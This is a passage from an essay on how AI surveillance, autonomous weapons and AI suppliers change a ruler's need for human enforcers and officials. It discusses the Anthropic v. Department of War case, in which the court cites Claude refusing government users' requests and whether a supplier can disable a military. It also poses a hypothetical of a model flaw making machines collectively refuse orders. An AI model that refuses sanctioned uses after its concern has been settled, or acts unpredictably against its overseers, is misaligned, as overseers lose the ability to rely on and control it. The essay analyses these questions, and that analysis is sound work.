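|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads license plates | Stop the car |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passing faces with a watch list | Question or arrest the person |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flags welfare applications | Investigate the applicant |
| Lavender | Israel | Marks suspected militants | Approve and carry out strikes |
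| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines records and flags people | Investigate and detain them |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognizes faces in the Moscow metro | Detain the person |

Lavender is a system for war, and the other five are for domestic use. None of the six arrests or shoots anyone by itself, so a ruler facing 100,000 people in a square would still need a human force to clear it. But a ruler who can identify the organizers may never face that crowd, because a few dozen officers can visit them at home. Surveillance can therefore reduce the number of police a ruler needs, even though it doesn't replace what they do.

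Automation can also make the cooperation of other officials unnecessary. Sania and colleagues found that several kinds of authoritarian practice depended on combining administrative records for law enforcement. Once the police can search those records themselves, a clerk can no longer stop them by refusing to hand over a file.

Sania and colleagues also found that human oversight often fails because the people using these systems don't follow the rules. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before approving a strike, although the army disputes their account of the system. An officer who approves every name isn't much of a check on the software, but she can still refuse the next one, and her refusal matters unless the government can let the software proceed without her.

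Some weapons already select their own targets in war. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and fire at an incoming missile without a person choosing the target, and Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radar. A machine can recognize missiles and radar transmitters much more easily than a protest leader in a crowd. The US military says humans make the final decisions in the recent fighting with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

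A weapon that needs nobody to choose its targets can still need many people for other tasks. In 2011 the US Air Force needed about 170 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts, to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Small modern drones need far fewer, but people still have to build, charge, transport and repair them.

Controlling a population also involves jobs that destroying an enemy doesn't, such as searching houses, guarding prisoners and separating the government's opponents from its supporters. Police in Dallas killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives in 2016, but officers steered it to him and set off the charge, and a machine that could control a city would have to do far more.

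### Two early arguments

In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke examines what happens when the people who do the fighting no longer risk getting hurt. He treats war as partly a way for two sides to learn, through their losses, who is stronger and who cares more. A battle between machines can show which side has better machines, but little about what either side would sacrifice. Gartzke therefore expects fighting to become more frequent and less decisive. A side that can find no enemy soldiers to shoot at will be tempted to attack civilians, since a government will replace lost machines but may give up after losing people.

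Most of the article is about war between countries, but the conclusion turns to controlling populations. Occupation takes a lot of labor, because "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." Gartzke thinks this need for labor helped end European colonialism, and that cheap ground robots could make occupation attractive again. Machines that can hold down a foreign population could do the same at home. On this account, democracy exists partly because coercing large populations became harder while governing by consent still took few resources, so automation could reverse the trend. Gartzke calls this part highly speculative.

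Gartzke's point about targets applies to a stolen election too. Opponents who can't hurt a ruler by destroying machines might attack the operators, engineers and officials behind them. The ruler would then have to protect those people or pay them more, and might come to depend on them more. But attacks on civilians would probably frighten away the moderate opponents needed for a large protest.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation completed in 2023, tested part of the argument about war. Its model suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefit. But robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for military intervention in a hypothetical scenario, and moral arguments mattered most. This provides little evidence that people will favor more wars once machines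 do the fighting. The dissertation doesn't cover repression at home.

Heather Roff made the argument about repression directly in a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She starts from a theory that leaders stay in office by rewarding a "winning coalition," the people whose support they need. Enforcers belong to that coalition because a ruler has to pay them and worry about their loyalty. A ruler would not have to reward autonomous weapons linked to facial recognition and online surveillance, and could also use them to frighten the rest of the coalition into obedience. Countries unable to develop such weapons could buy them, perhaps on the black market.

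Roff considers the objection that rulers also need bureaucracies, whose members expect something in return. Roff replies that every earlier system of terror relied on people, who are corruptible and fickle, so past experience may not apply. Roff also considers the objection that people eventually rise up against constant terror, but answers only that they may not, especially where the ruler has oil money or foreign aid.

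One reader of the post suggested a nearer-term version, in which people operate riot-control robots remotely. The government would need fewer operators than police, could record everything they did, and could put them in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists would watch them. Robots could also use less lethal force than frightened officers do, which would give protesters fewer martyrs. The systems that Sania and colleagues describe are closer to this version than to Roff's, since they help human enforcers rather than replace them. A ruler would still have to keep those enforcers content, but could need fewer of them.

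### A company that can refuse

A government that buys its AI from a company also needs that company's cooperation. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War under contracts that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on February 26. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Department ordered its removal within 180 days.

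Hegseth's decision rested on two laws, so two courts reviewed it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim" and found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

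On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic said Congress had meant hostile countries and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, and held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA, a technology industry association, had supported Anthropic in the case.)

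In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's influence over how its models behave. It noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Department unsure that Claude would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that the majority's reading treats any contractor as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce terms the Department finds too restrictive.

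Under this ruling, a supplier's ability to refuse can be enough reason to exclude it. A government that excludes such suppliers will be left with those least likely to refuse an order after it loses an election. The ruling can still be defended on democratic grounds, because voters choose the government, not Anthropic, and a company able to disable an army could disable one that was protecting the rightful winner. The government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

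The dispute also gives a rough idea of how much one supplier's refusal can achieve. The Department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So it expected to be able to replace Claude, but not immediately. Anthropic refused new contract terms rather than suddenly withdrawing its models, so the case doesn't show what a withdrawal would do. The government might also be able to prevent one. According to the California court, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to fill government orders.

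Other suppliers are a bigger limit on Anthropic's power. If a government needs only one of four capable companies, all four have to refuse for a boycott to work. Even if each were 80 percent likely to refuse independently, the chance that all four would is only about 41 percent. Each extra supplier therefore weakens a boycott, whereas extra citizens strengthen a protest. And if a government can run a model whose files anyone can download, no supplier can withdraw it.

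Employees may be able to spread a refusal from one company to another. Workers at OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. In 2018, Google employees protested the company's contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, but the military continued the project with other companies.

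Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### When the ruler can't control the machines

A ruler who replaces people with AI may end up less secure. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is becoming a source of power that neither law nor the state can control. Governments adopt it for efficiency, build it into their basic functions, and then find it hard to remove. Veitch thinks authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies, much as even the strictest government can't stop pollution from blowing across its border.

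The judges in the Anthropic case had a more ordinary version of this worry. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A ruler whose survival depended on such a system would have even more reason to worry than a department buying software.

Suppose a ruler needs 700 of 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an order to fire. About 100 will refuse, and the ruler is almost certain to survive. Now suppose 1,000 machines that all run the same model replace the soldiers, and there is a 10 percent chance that a flaw in the model makes them all refuse. The average number of refusals is the same, but the ruler now has a 10 percent chance of losing the whole force.

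Real soldiers don't decide independently, and a lopsided election result can make many of them refuse orders together. A flaw in an AI model would have no connection to the result unless its designers had built one in. Unreliable machines could therefore make a ruler less secure without giving the ruler more reason to obey an election.

### Signs that fewer people are needed

The number of machines each operator controls is fairly simple to track. If one person flies one police drone today and supervises twenty in a few years, the government needs fewer operators for the same patrols. What the machines do when the connection fails matters even more, because machines that carry on, rather than landing or stopping, don't need their operators.

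When software recommends a target or an arrest, how often people reject the recommendation is the useful measure of whether the government still needs them. Officers who reject 15 percent of matches are doing something the software can't. If they reject almost none for years, the government could remove them with little effect.

Contracts and maintenance schedules can show how long a force would last if its suppliers refused to help. The Department of War's 180-day deadline for removing Claude is one indication. A shorter deadline next time would suggest that suppliers had become easier to replace. So would a contract that let the government keep the model's files and retrain it without the company that made it.

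Roff's argument suggests watching how rulers treat ordinary soldiers and police. If a ruler no longer needs them, their pay and privileges should fall without the ruler losing control. Total security spending is a less useful sign, because it can rise when a government buys machines and, as Dragu and Gieczewski showed, even when the government's protection is getting worse.

Governments will keep many of these figures secret, but strikes and breakdowns are harder to hide. When a third of a city's police call in sick, or a supplier's service fails for a day, outsiders can see how many patrols and arrests continue. If more continue with each disruption, the government is depending less on those officers or that supplier.
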